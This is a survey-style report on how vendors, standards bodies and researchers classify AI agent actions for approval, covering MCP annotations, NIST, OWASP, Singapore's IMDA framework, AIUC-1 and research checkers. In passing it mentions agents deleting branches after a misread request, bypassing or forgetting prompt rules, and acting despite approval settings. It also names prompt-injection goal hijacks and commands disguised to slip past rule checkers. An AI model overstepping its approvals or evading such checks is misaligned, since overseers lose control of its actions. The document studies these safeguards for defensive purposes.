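The Model Context Protocol blog turned Hefner's objection into the first of five tentative questions for judging any new label:

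- What would a client do differently because of it?
- Is it useful if the server isn't trusted?
- Could a server put the information in an existing field for custom data instead?
- Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
- Is it a hint or a contract?

The custom field suits a company that runs both the server and the client, because the company can decide what its own entries mean. The field is also useful for trying out an idea before proposing a standard. It cannot change how off-the-shelf clients behave, since they don't recognise the company's entries.

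The last two questions can conflict. The trust and sensitivity labels help with combinations, which the blog describes as especially valuable. But a client that relies on them to stop private data from leaving needs them to be true, and the blog says that a label that must be true is really a contract and belongs elsewhere. One way to reduce the conflict would be to let such labels tighten the rules but never loosen them. If a server wrongly marked a result as malicious, the user would see an extra prompt. If it failed to mark a malicious result, the client would be no worse off than it is today, provided it didn't treat the missing mark as a sign of safety.

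People who use MCP also disagree about how many labels they need. According to the blog, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want a richer set of labels.

An interest group with participants from GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies now reviews the proposals together. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, listed the per-call, trust and governance proposals as drafts, along with one about which models suit which tools. A draft has a sponsor but is still under informal review. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. One open question is whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a larger vocabulary that others can extend.

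In May, the Model Context Protocol's official index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, listed none of the proposals for new annotations as accepted or final. The specification's next revision came out on 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists substantial changes to how clients and servers communicate, but none to the four labels.

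## Government and standards bodies: classifying tools, threats and whole systems

Vendors write permission rules for their own products, but government agencies and standards bodies write for thousands of organisations whose agents they will never see, so most of them classify something other than individual actions. NIST, the US standards agency, has classified the tools agents use. OWASP, a community of software security specialists, has classified threats. The AIUC-1 standard lists controls that a company should have. Singapore's guidance is closest to a vendor's scheme because it names kinds of action that a person should approve.

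### NIST's two taxonomies of tools

NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop on agents' tools in January 2025 and published the lessons that August. According to NIST, nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agents' tools. NIST wanted one so that developers could tell each other what their agents can do, and so that researchers and users could report flaws by category of tool.

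Participants proposed seven ways to sort tools:

- functionality: what the tool lets the agent do
- access patterns: whether the tool can reach outside resources, and whether it can write as well as read
- risk: how severe the possible harm is, whether the effects linger, and whether someone can reverse them
- reliability: whether the tool works consistently, and whether a given model can use it consistently
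- modality: the form in which the agent uses the tool, such as plain text or robot commands
- monitoring: how easily people can observe the tool's effects, for instance in existing logs
- autonomy: how much discretion the agent has to use the tool without the user

NIST developed two of these, functionality and access patterns, into taxonomies. The functional taxonomy is an inventory of what an agent's tools are for:

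| Purpose | Type of tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internet search, internal databases, voice |
| Reasoning | Planning | Breaking a task into parts |
| Reasoning | Analysis | Calculators, simulations |
| Reasoning | Resource management | Memory |
| Action | Authentication | Logins, CAPTCHAs, wallets |
| Action | Computer use | Operating websites and applications |
| Action | Running code | Code interpreters, file operations |
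| Action | Software extensions | Calendars, social media |
| Action | Physical extensions | Robotic arms, laboratory tools |
| Action | Human interaction | Phone calls |
| Action | Agent interaction | Subagents, other companies' agents |

A developer could use this list to tell customers which abilities an agent has and which the developer has restricted, but it is too coarse for deciding which actions need approval. It puts copying a file and erasing one under the same type. It also groups logins, CAPTCHAs and wallets together, whereas OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents lets a user approve a login in advance but requires confirmation just before the agent solves a CAPTCHA or makes a payment.

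The access taxonomy combines what an agent can change with how far its surroundings can be trusted:

| Environment | Read-only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a chosen set of documents | Using a single application | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a topic across the web | Browser use | Computer use |

A coding agent such as Claude Code belongs at the top right when it works on the user's own code. A browser agent such as Claude in Chrome belongs in the middle of the bottom row, because strangers write the pages it reads and it can change only what websites allow. The columns also resemble Codex's three sandbox modes.

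An agent can change cells during a job. If a coding agent downloads a stranger's repository, its environment is no longer trusted, even though its tools are the same. The cells also classify an agent's set-up rather than its individual actions, so a browser agent that "likes" a post is in the same cell as one that pays the rent. NIST suggests that organisations add finer grades of write permission and trust.

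Each of the seven approaches has strengths and weaknesses, and some depend on facts outside the tool, so NIST did not choose one. The risk of a deletion tool, for example, depends on whether a company connects it to a test database or to live customer records, which the tool's maker may not know. Access and autonomy can also depend on how a developer sets the tool up. The approaches can build on one another, since a company might use a ranking of risks to decide what to monitor. Some participants wanted to combine several approaches, and NIST encouraged organisations to create taxonomies for their own needs. Separate taxonomies help each organisation but make flaw reports harder to compare, and making them comparable was one reason for wanting a taxonomy.

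### NIST's later work on agents

CAISI has since concentrated on security and identity. In January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters thought established cybersecurity practices still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to publish guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The report's abstract doesn't mention categories of action.

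NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, has three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research that includes how agents prove their identity. NIST also asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. A permission scheme needs reliable identities to establish which agent is making a request and for whom, but identity doesn't determine whether that agent should ask before deleting a file. NIST's description of the initiative contains no action categories, and its 2025 taxonomies still appear to be the closest it has come to defining any.

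### OWASP classifies threats

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of what it considers the most critical security risks facing AI agents. More than 100 people contributed, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), and the expert review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) gives the ten headings:

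1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Most of these categories describe how something goes wrong, so the same action can fall under several. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first few. Goal hijack occurs when malicious content changes an agent's objectives. Tool misuse is the harmful use of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Identity and privilege abuse includes unintentionally reusing or leaking inherited credentials.

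Anthropic's incident in which an agent misread "clean up old branches" would therefore count as tool misuse, because an ambiguous request led the agent to misuse a legitimate command. If a prompt injection had told the agent to delete the same branches, the incident would be a goal hijack. If the agent had deleted them with credentials it had inherited and should not have reused, it would be privilege abuse. The loss is the same in all three cases, but a company would prevent the first by clarifying requests, the second by keeping hostile text away from the agent, and the third by restricting the agent's credentials.

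The list is less useful for deciding when an agent should ask for approval, because an action can warrant a prompt even when there is no threat. If a user asks an agent to permanently delete 300 newsletters and it does, nobody has hijacked its goal or misused its tools. A permission scheme might still require confirmation, because the user may have forgotten that one newsletter contains a receipt.

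### Singapore lists actions that a person should approve

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A version published in May and updated in June takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

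IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) classifies at two levels. Before an organisation deploys an agent, it should assess the whole use case. The severity of possible harm depends on:

- how much error the field can tolerate
- the agent's access to sensitive data
- its access to external systems
- the range of actions it can take
- how easily someone can reverse them

The likelihood of harm depends on other factors, such as how autonomous the agent is, how complex its task is and how much untrusted content it is exposed to. Using an outside supplier can also increase the risk if the organisation can see little of how the agent works.

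IMDA's idea of reversibility includes legal consequences. A company can restore an old value in a database but may still be bound by a contract or sale that the change triggered.

Once the agent is running, the organisation should define which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests four groups:

| Group | IMDA's examples |
|---|---|
| High-stakes actions and decisions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, anything that could create liability |
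| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments |
| Unusual behaviour | Using a system outside the agent's job, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a certain amount |

The first two groups resemble vendors' lists. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, whereas under the Model Context Protocol a tool's maker could label the same action non-destructive.

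The third group adds a different trigger, which is how unusual an action is. Choosing a delivery route is routine and would need approval only because this route is much longer than usual. This trigger could catch mistakes nobody thought to list. However, it depends on knowing what is normal, so it will probably work better for an agent that plans deliveries every day than for a personal assistant whose tasks keep changing.

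IMDA leaves the thresholds to each organisation. In one arrangement it describes, the agent needs approval at every significant step, such as making a payment. In another, with more autonomy, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Two companies could both follow the guidance and treat the same $20 purchase differently.

IMDA suggests denying actions by default when no approval policy covers them or when the human supervisor is unreachable. Google's sample instructions for screen-using agents instead allow unlisted actions by default. IMDA's default is safer when the policy has gaps, but it would stop more harmless work.

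IMDA also prefers controls that don't rely on the model following instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, it recommends enforcing approvals through the system because an agent can bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt, as Summer Yue's did.

### Making approval meaningful

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear and warns against long logs that people have to decipher. This fits Hossain and colleagues' experiment, in which people approved the fewest forbidden actions when they saw a one-sentence description of the combined consequence. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before someone approves or rejects the request.

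IMDA also suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. An organisation could find out which by planting a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic did when it tested how people responded to permission prompts.

### How companies in Singapore's framework sort actions

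Dayos, a company that automates office software, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Vendors' lists rarely include the last criterion, which concerns the reviewer more than the action.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
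|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act once the user confirms, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Updating the list of accounts, correcting links between systems | Diagnose the problem, then act if an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Releasing software to live users, changing security or permissions | Nothing |

Dayos automates password resets because it considers them fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of tier 1 actions every two weeks. OpenAI's guide puts the final step of changing a password in its strictest level, where the user takes over. A company's help desk can verify its own staff and issue another password, while OpenAI's guide has to cover any account on any website. But a second reset doesn't undo what an impostor did with the first password, and an audit every two weeks could find the mistaken reset too late.

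An action's tier can also depend on how someone words the request. Dayos puts "access requests" in tier 1 and "permission modifications" in tier 3, but giving an employee access to a folder could be either.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, sorts actions mainly by tool. It can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make network requests. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. These durations are surprising if they are meant to reflect risk, because a shell command can do everything a file edit can and more. Tencent reduces the danger by monitoring commands for signs of tampering. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again.

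The drug company MSD classifies whole agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent can do, which data it can use and how closely people supervise it. Before launch, lower-level agents get a quick review, mid-level agents get an impact assessment, and higher-level agents may need architectural review and testing. By default, MSD also restricts agents built into other companies' software to that software, so it draws the trust boundary around each supplier's product. MSD still needs rules for individual actions, and it is building software to enforce them while its most autonomous agents run.

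### AIUC-1 checks for controls

AIUC-1 is a private standard under which companies that sell agents can seek certification. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the standard's ambition to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used audit in which an outside accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data.

The January 2026 version has 49 controls in six areas, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A control is a safeguard or procedure that an auditor can look for. Four of them bear directly on agents' actions:

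- Under B006, the company restricts the agent to actions that fit its declared purpose.
- Under C001, the company defines its own taxonomy of risks, including those from tool calls.
- Under D003, the company prevents tool calls that are unauthorised, reach restricted information or go beyond the agent's intended scope.
- Under D004, outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months.

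These controls concern whether the agent has authority to act. None of the four singles out deletions, payments or irreversible actions, so a company has to decide where those belong in its own taxonomy. Two companies could both have the controls in place even if one authorises its agent to issue refunds of any size and the other requires approval for each refund. An auditor could confirm that each agent stays within its limits, but a customer comparing the two would also need to know what the limits are.

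LatticeFlow's summary of D003 calls for "safeguards and technical controls", while CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* has "safeguards or technical controls". Under CompliancePoint's wording, a company might satisfy the requirement in an audit with a staff procedure alone.

The certificate is also new. *What to Make of AIUC-1* argues that the certificate's worth will depend on how well its structure, governance and acceptance by buyers hold up under scrutiny.

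### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines largely by use, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article does not list actions such as deleting, paying or sending.

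Article 14 sets a rule for one situation, when an organisation uses a high-risk system to identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the organisation acts on it. The rule covers any action the organisation takes next, from a phone call to an arrest, because the danger lies in relying on a mistaken match.

An agent that ranks job applicants may therefore fall under Article 14 even if it only reads files and writes a report. A coding agent that can erase a company's main database may fall outside the article if the company uses it for ordinary software work. A vendor's permission scheme would probably classify the coding agent as riskier.

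### How many frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compare a taxonomy for auditors with 18 other frameworks, including laws, technical standards and academic catalogues. Their Agentic AI category covers risks from autonomous actions, tool use and groups of agents working together. For each framework, they recorded whether at least one risk in a category had a close match, only a weaker match or no match. Their results for four of the eight published categories are:

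| Category | Close match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Five frameworks closely match agentic risks: OWASP's list, AIUC-1, a profile for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and an academic catalogue called AIR 2024. The EU AI Act and NIST's general framework for managing AI risk match them less closely. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is legally binding like the EU AI Act, does not match them at all.

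Galdon Clavell and colleagues say the gap exists because governments and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, while agents came into wide use in about eighteen months. They advise auditors who assess an agent against the EU AI Act to also use OWASP's list, AIUC-1 or the Cloud Security Alliance's profile. This would help auditors find agent-specific threats and controls, but they would still lack a common list of actions that need approval, since neither OWASP's headings nor AIUC-1's controls provide one.

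The counts are rough, since the researchers matched the frameworks by hand and call the results tentative. A framework counts if it has a single close match, so the totals don't show how thoroughly each one covers agents. Some of the 11 frameworks without a match have narrow subjects, such as data privacy or algorithmic bias, which gave their writers little reason to discuss agents. Agentic AI is also not the only subject with thin coverage, as environmental impact has even fewer matches.

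The paper's text names only four frameworks that directly cover agents and says they all date from 2025 or later, but its table also gives AIR 2024 a close match. The paper also lists "insufficient observability" among OWASP's ten categories, although none of the ten headings has that name.

The choice of categories may also make the EU AI Act look weaker on agents than it is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues put the loss of meaningful human control in a separate category, Autonomy and Agency, which they have not yet published and did not include in the comparison. Article 14 might match that category well. All three researchers work at Eticas, which sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing frameworks need a supplement.

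Their method for turning a named risk into a test has revealed little about agents so far. The paper's worked example uses published results on whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 reveals email addresses from its conversation. The model revealed them in none of the trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The researchers have run the full process only on privacy and bias. A comparable test for an agent would have to measure what it does with its tools, such as how often it deletes something the user wanted to keep.

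## Research proposals: permissions as types, tiers and formal rules

Vendors and standards bodies mostly write rules for everyone who uses a product or works in an organisation. Some researchers instead design systems in which each user sets the rules. A July 2026 review by Michael and Roesner compared 21 such systems with five commercial agents.

They found 30 candidates by following citations from influential papers and earlier surveys. They excluded nine that didn't cover tool-using agents, didn't let users set rules or didn't describe a concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source program. Michael did most of the sorting, so another reader might have classified some systems differently.

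### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner divide each system into three stages.

| Stage | What it covers | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The form in which the user states a policy and the system stores it | Ordinary language, labels such as "private", a menu such as "always/once/never", structured rules, program code |
| Derivation | How the system gets from the user's statement to the stored policy | AI predicts the policy from the task, AI translates the statement, fixed software translates it, or the system uses it unchanged |
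| Enforcement | How the system detects an action that breaks the policy | An AI model judges it, AI-written code checks it, ordinary code checks it, or the user decides each time |

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that uses all three stages. A user can type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A language model translates this into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. When the agent tries to read the calendar, code supplied by the calendar's maker checks whether the permission covers the request. The user may grant too much access, the model may mistranslate the instruction, or the checking code may have a bug. Permissions can also overlap, so removing one doesn't end the agent's access if another still covers the same dates.

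Michael and Roesner found three common aims across the 21 systems. Twelve systems keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting ordinary language. Eleven express policies in a formal language with precise rules that software can check. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same result.

Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the 21 systems fully achieves all three aims. They name AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest, but AC4A never spells out its formal language and PRUDENTIA prompts the user too often. However, the review's lists place a third system, FORGE, under all three aims. FORGE's users write rules in ordinary language, an AI model translates them into a logic language called Datalog, and ordinary code enforces the result. Michael and Roesner don't explain why FORGE falls short, so combining all three aims may be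 less rare than they suggest.

None of the 21 teams proved that its enforcement code works correctly. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

### One mailbox, two modes

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents by creating new accounts, connecting them to a test Gmail account or a folder, and trying tasks under each available setting.

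ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT operated a remote browser and opened Gmail without approval. The researchers found no permission settings for that browser. The mailbox was equally private in both modes, but the permission covered chat mode's connection to Gmail, not the website. The difference is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI considered one route safer. ChatGPT agent may still have asked before sending a message, as it nearly always did in OpenAI's 2025 tests, but users couldn't set a rule about opening the mailbox.

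Labels in the settings could also be misleading. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they could not revoke a session's access to a folder from within the app, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. All five products are closed-source and change often, so these observations describe how they behaved that summer.

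### AgentTrust: types, risk levels and verdicts

Chenglin Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs, mostly with fixed rules. It uses three separate lists:

- eleven action types: reading, writing or deleting a file, running a shell command, making a network request, executing code, querying a database, calling another program's interface, accessing credentials, changing system settings, and "unknown"
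- five risk levels: none, low, medium, high and critical
- four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review

An action with a "warn" verdict still runs, while "review" refers it to a person or a second policy.

The types mostly describe how an action is carried out, so sending an email and making a payment could both count as calls to another program's interface. They can also overlap. In one of Yang's examples, a shell command that deletes a system file has the type "file delete". The type sets a starting level of risk, which 42 text patterns and 170 rules can raise. If several rules match, AgentTrust applies the strictest verdict. If nothing matches, it allows the action.

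Yang labelled the test cases using a written rubric that maps risk to a verdict. An action that can't be undone without outside help, such as a backup, is at least high risk. Risk rises as the action reaches beyond the project folder to the user's other files, the system or the internet, and also if it involves credentials. The verdict is "allow" for no or low risk, "warn" for medium risk and "block" for anything higher. If the steps conflict, the verdict is "review".

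The rubric has no step for checking whether the user requested the action. Taken literally, it would block the permanent deletion of 300 newsletters even if the user had named every one in the request. Claude Code's and Codex's reviewers can treat such a request as a reason to allow the deletion.

On 300 test cases, AgentTrust gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time but the right risk level only 73.7% of the time. The gap is partly because high and critical risks both lead to "block", so confusing them doesn't change the verdict. In a run with four extra rules, about 35 of the 73 risk-level errors were mix-ups between the two. Yang considers the boundary between them subjective even for people. Two permission schemes could likewise disagree about how dangerous an action is and still respond identically.

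AgentTrust missed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. When Yang added a language model to review every action the rules hadn't blocked, misses fell to 0.8% and false alarms rose to 9.0%.

A second set of 630 cases included commands disguised to evade text patterns. AgentTrust rewrites such commands into plainer forms before it applies its rules. Switching this step off raised its miss rate on the set from 6.4% to 15.7%. The paper reports verdict accuracy on this set as 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in another, without explaining the difference. Neither figure measures how well AgentTrust handles unfamiliar cases, because Yang had added rules for cases it missed and kept those cases in the test.

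Yang also labelled the 300 cases alone, so the results partly measure agreement with one person's judgement. AgentTrust's detector for multi-step attacks, such as reading a password file, encoding it and posting it online, made no difference to the scores. Both sets test actions one at a time, so they couldn't show whether the detector works.

### Permissions tied to credentials

A scheme can also limit which credentials an agent holds before the agent makes any tool calls. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes setting these limits separately for each task. An agent without access to the email service can't use it to send out private data, even after a prompt injection.

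Noyan defines 15 permissions, each matching a type of credential that a company could issue, such as an access token for the workplace chat service Slack. An agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The employee's department may use it. In Noyan's fictional company, for example, the legal department can't query the database.
- A classifier predicts from the employee's request that the task needs it.
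- It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the database and sending external email.

For example, an engineering agent summarising a page of the company's internal wiki would receive permission only to read the wiki, although its department may use twelve other tools.

Noyan groups the permissions by subject: code, knowledge, communication, data and session files. A separate set of three risk tiers determines how confident the classifier must be before it grants a permission.

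| Tier | Default | Example | Subject group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Opening a pull request | Code |
| 2 | Grant with justification | Exporting a file | Session files |
| 3 | Permit | Reading a file the user uploaded | Session files |

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which colleagues can review before accepting. Noyan doesn't say specifically why agents can't open one by default, but the most likely reason is the paper's general distinction between reading and writing. Reading mainly risks exfiltration, while writing can leave lasting changes or let an agent impersonate someone. A pull request could carry both risks of writing, since it may appear under an employee's name and its code stays in the product if colleagues accept it.

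A looser default is also defensible, because a pull request doesn't change the main code until someone accepts it. Anthropic's March rules for Claude Code treated skipping that review as the danger. Even under the stricter default, though, the classifier should be confident enough to grant permission when an employee asks an agent to fix a bug and open a pull request.

Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the three checks together. The paper evaluates 600 artificial requests meant for training the classifier. A language model wrote the requests from the fictional company's policy without seeing the list of permissions, and a separate model call labelled the permissions each request needed. At first, 46 requests needed a permission that the requesting department lacked. Many of these were reasonable, such as finance staff needing the issue tracker. After Noyan revised the policy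 and generated the requests again, only 3 did. A company could use the same method to find gaps in its own policy before its agents run into them.

A reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the reviewer and the model on permissions was 0.917, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.967 after the same reviewer reconsidered the disagreements, so the higher figure is weaker evidence. Their labels for whether a task's data was of low, medium or high sensitivity matched only 60% of the time. As with AgentTrust's risk levels, a graded judgement was harder to reproduce than a concrete decision.

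The design has other weaknesses. The classifier reads only the opening request, but an agent investigating a fault may discover halfway through that it needs another tool. Permissions are also broad, so an agent given external email access for one customer could write to others. The list has no separate permissions for deleting or paying, so those actions can't have their own defaults.

### Scoring a whole agent

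Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, classify whole agents. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy
- scope of decisions
- how far its actions compound over time
- authority to act
- reach into other systems
- blast radius
- memory
- reversibility
- control over other agents
- sensitivity of its data
- risk from combining data
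- routes by which data can leave

An agent is high risk if it receives even one score of 3 or is fully autonomous. The tier determines how closely a company should supervise the agent. Low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, while high-risk ones need measures such as outside validation and may need the board's approval.

ARC can't rank individual actions. A mail agent has one score for reversibility, whether it is about to archive a newsletter or permanently delete the whole mailbox. A company would need a second scheme to decide when the agent must ask for permission.

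Liu and colleagues illustrate ARC with hypothetical agents but don't test it on real ones. Five of their seven profiles are:

| Agent | Total out of 36 | Dimensions scored 3 | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | Autonomy, compounding, memory, data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | System reach, routes for data to leave | High |
| Decision-support system | 17 | Data sensitivity | High |
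| Transaction agent | 15 | None | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 14 | None | Medium |

The transaction agent's score for authority to act looks like a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe such agents as making purchases and payments, yet give theirs a 1, which means "read-only or advisory". Full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, which alone would make the agent high risk. The autocomplete tool's rating is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues expect tools that only suggest code to be low risk, but they rate this one medium because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

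An agent is low risk only if every dimension scores 1, and a single 2 makes it medium. The average score therefore can't help to separate low risk from medium, although Liu and colleagues say it does. They want one serious risk to count however safe the agent is otherwise, which is reasonable for deciding how much supervision it needs. But one wrong score can then change the tier, and they acknowledge that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently.

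### Comparing designs by experiment

None of these three evaluations measured how users respond when a scheme asks them to decide. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways of involving the user. It implements six permission assistants, which manage the user's part in permission decisions, and tests them in three scenarios with three simulated users.

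Brigham and colleagues explain the need for user input with a mailbox example. Someone emails the agent asking it to forward the details of a family reunion. A label for the action "send email" can't show whether the sender is a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell.

In the tests, user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and AI assistance could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every context, and Brigham and colleagues conclude that designers must allow for users who tire of prompts. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, such a rule did not always suit later cases. For instance, if a user approved the reunion request, an assistant might infer that it could send travel plans to anyone claiming to be family.

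Simulated users make it easy to test every design under the same conditions, but they may not get tired or careless the way real people do. In Yan's experiment with real people, approving each action stopped more of the agent's overreach than writing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues note that leaving the decision to an AI reviewer also stopped more overreach than the rules did. The rules probably did worse partly because their categories didn't cover every action.

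## The same actions under each scheme, and whether the schemes disagree about danger

Running the same actions through several permission schemes is a better test of whether their designers disagree about danger than comparing the schemes' wording. The schemes use such different categories that comparing the wording reveals little.

The table shows how four schemes treat seven actions: Claude Code in auto mode, Codex with its recommended sandbox and Auto-review switched on, OpenAI's guide for developers of screen-using agents, and the Model Context Protocol's labels. Each action would help with the user's request, but the user hasn't named it. For example, the user says "get this project running" and the agent wants to install a package. "Open" means the published rules don't settle whether the action runs, waits or stops. "Review" means Codex sends the action to its reviewer. The last column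 gives the label that fits the protocol's definitions and the response its designers suggest.

| Action | Claude Code | Codex | OpenAI's screen-agent guide | Protocol labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a project file | Allow, unless the file predates the session and its loss would be irreversible | Allow without review, unless the command looks dangerous | Ask every time | Destructive: warn first |
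| Force-push to a shared branch | Block | Review | Open | Destructive: warn first |
| Install a package the project declares | Allow | Review on the user's computer; in the cloud, set-up installs it before the agent starts | Ask every time | Open |
| Email a stranger | Open, but block sensitive details the user hasn't authorised for that recipient | Review, unless the tool's labels exempt it | Ask every time | Open |
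| Create an access key for an online account | Open, but block grants of permissions | Review, unless the tool's labels exempt it | Ask every time | Open |
| Pay for an item | Open | Review, unless the tool's labels exempt it | Ask every time | Open |
| Read private mail | Open, but block if the organisation has listed the mailbox as sensitive | Allow if the tool's maker labelled it read-only and non-destructive | Open | Read-only: skip the prompt |

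Ten of the 28 cells are open, and four of those are Claude Code's. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current list of what the classifier blocks and allows, covers force-pushes, cloud storage and shared computing clusters in detail but doesn't mention payments, ordinary email or creating an access key. The classifier may still block many cases of key creation, because it blocks the agent from printing a live credential and commands that create a key often print it.

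Codex has no open cells because its trigger determines who examines each action. However, OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention payments or force-pushes, so a developer can work out that the reviewer will receive them but not what it will decide.

In OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents, a force-push could count as deleting data, which needs confirmation every time, or as entering model-written code into a tool, which the user can approve in advance. The guide has no entry for reading mail, though OpenAI advises keeping a person involved in "authenticated flows", meaning tasks that require a login. The protocol's four cells are open because none of its labels covers money, lasting access, a stranger's code or sending a message.

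### Five causes of difference

Two schemes can treat the same action differently for at least five reasons:

- Trigger: one scheme examines the action and the other doesn't.
- Environment: the action can do more damage, or is harder to undo, where one of the agents works.
- Threat in view: the designers prepared for different sources of harm, such as hostile web pages or overeager agents.
- Tolerance for interruption: the designers accept different numbers of unnecessary prompts and blocks.
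- Judgement of harm: the designers agree on everything else but disagree about how bad the result would be.

Designers disagree about danger only when they judge an action's harm differently. Two designers can agree exactly on how dangerous an action is and still differ on how much interruption to tolerate, which also involves values because it weighs people's time against their safety.

| Action | Main difference | Most likely causes |
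|---|---|---|
| Delete a project file | Codex allows it, while the guide requires confirmation | Environment and trigger |
| Force-push | Claude Code blocks it, while Codex reviews it | Trigger |
| Install a declared package | Claude Code allows it, while the guide requires confirmation | Threat in view and environment |
| Email a stranger | The guide covers all messages, Claude Code only sensitive content | Environment, and perhaps judgement of harm |
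| Create an access key | The guide requires confirmation, while the labels don't cover lasting access | Threat in view |
| Pay for an item | The guide requires confirmation, while Claude Code has no rule | Environment |
| Read private mail | The labels let a client skip the prompt, while Claude Code can block access to a listed mailbox | Threat in view, and perhaps judgement of harm |

The two schemes probably produce similar outcomes for a force-push, even though that row of the table looks like a disagreement. Both can allow a force-push if the user clearly asked for it. After a vague request, Claude Code blocks it, and Codex's reviewer should deny any force-push it rates as high-risk.

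The differences in the row on packages have several causes. Claude Code lets the agent install a declared package because somebody has already put it on the project's list. On a user's computer, Codex reviews the same installation only because the download needs the network. In Codex's cloud version, setup installs declared packages while the project's secrets are still available, so OpenAI can hardly consider such packages too dangerous to install unattended.

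OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents does require confirmation before the agent installs newly downloaded software. But the obvious threat there is a web page that persuades the agent to download malware, and the agent usually has no project list to check the download against. Anthropic also has a rule for suspect sources, under which Claude Code's classifier blocks an installation that uses a public package registry instead of the company's own.

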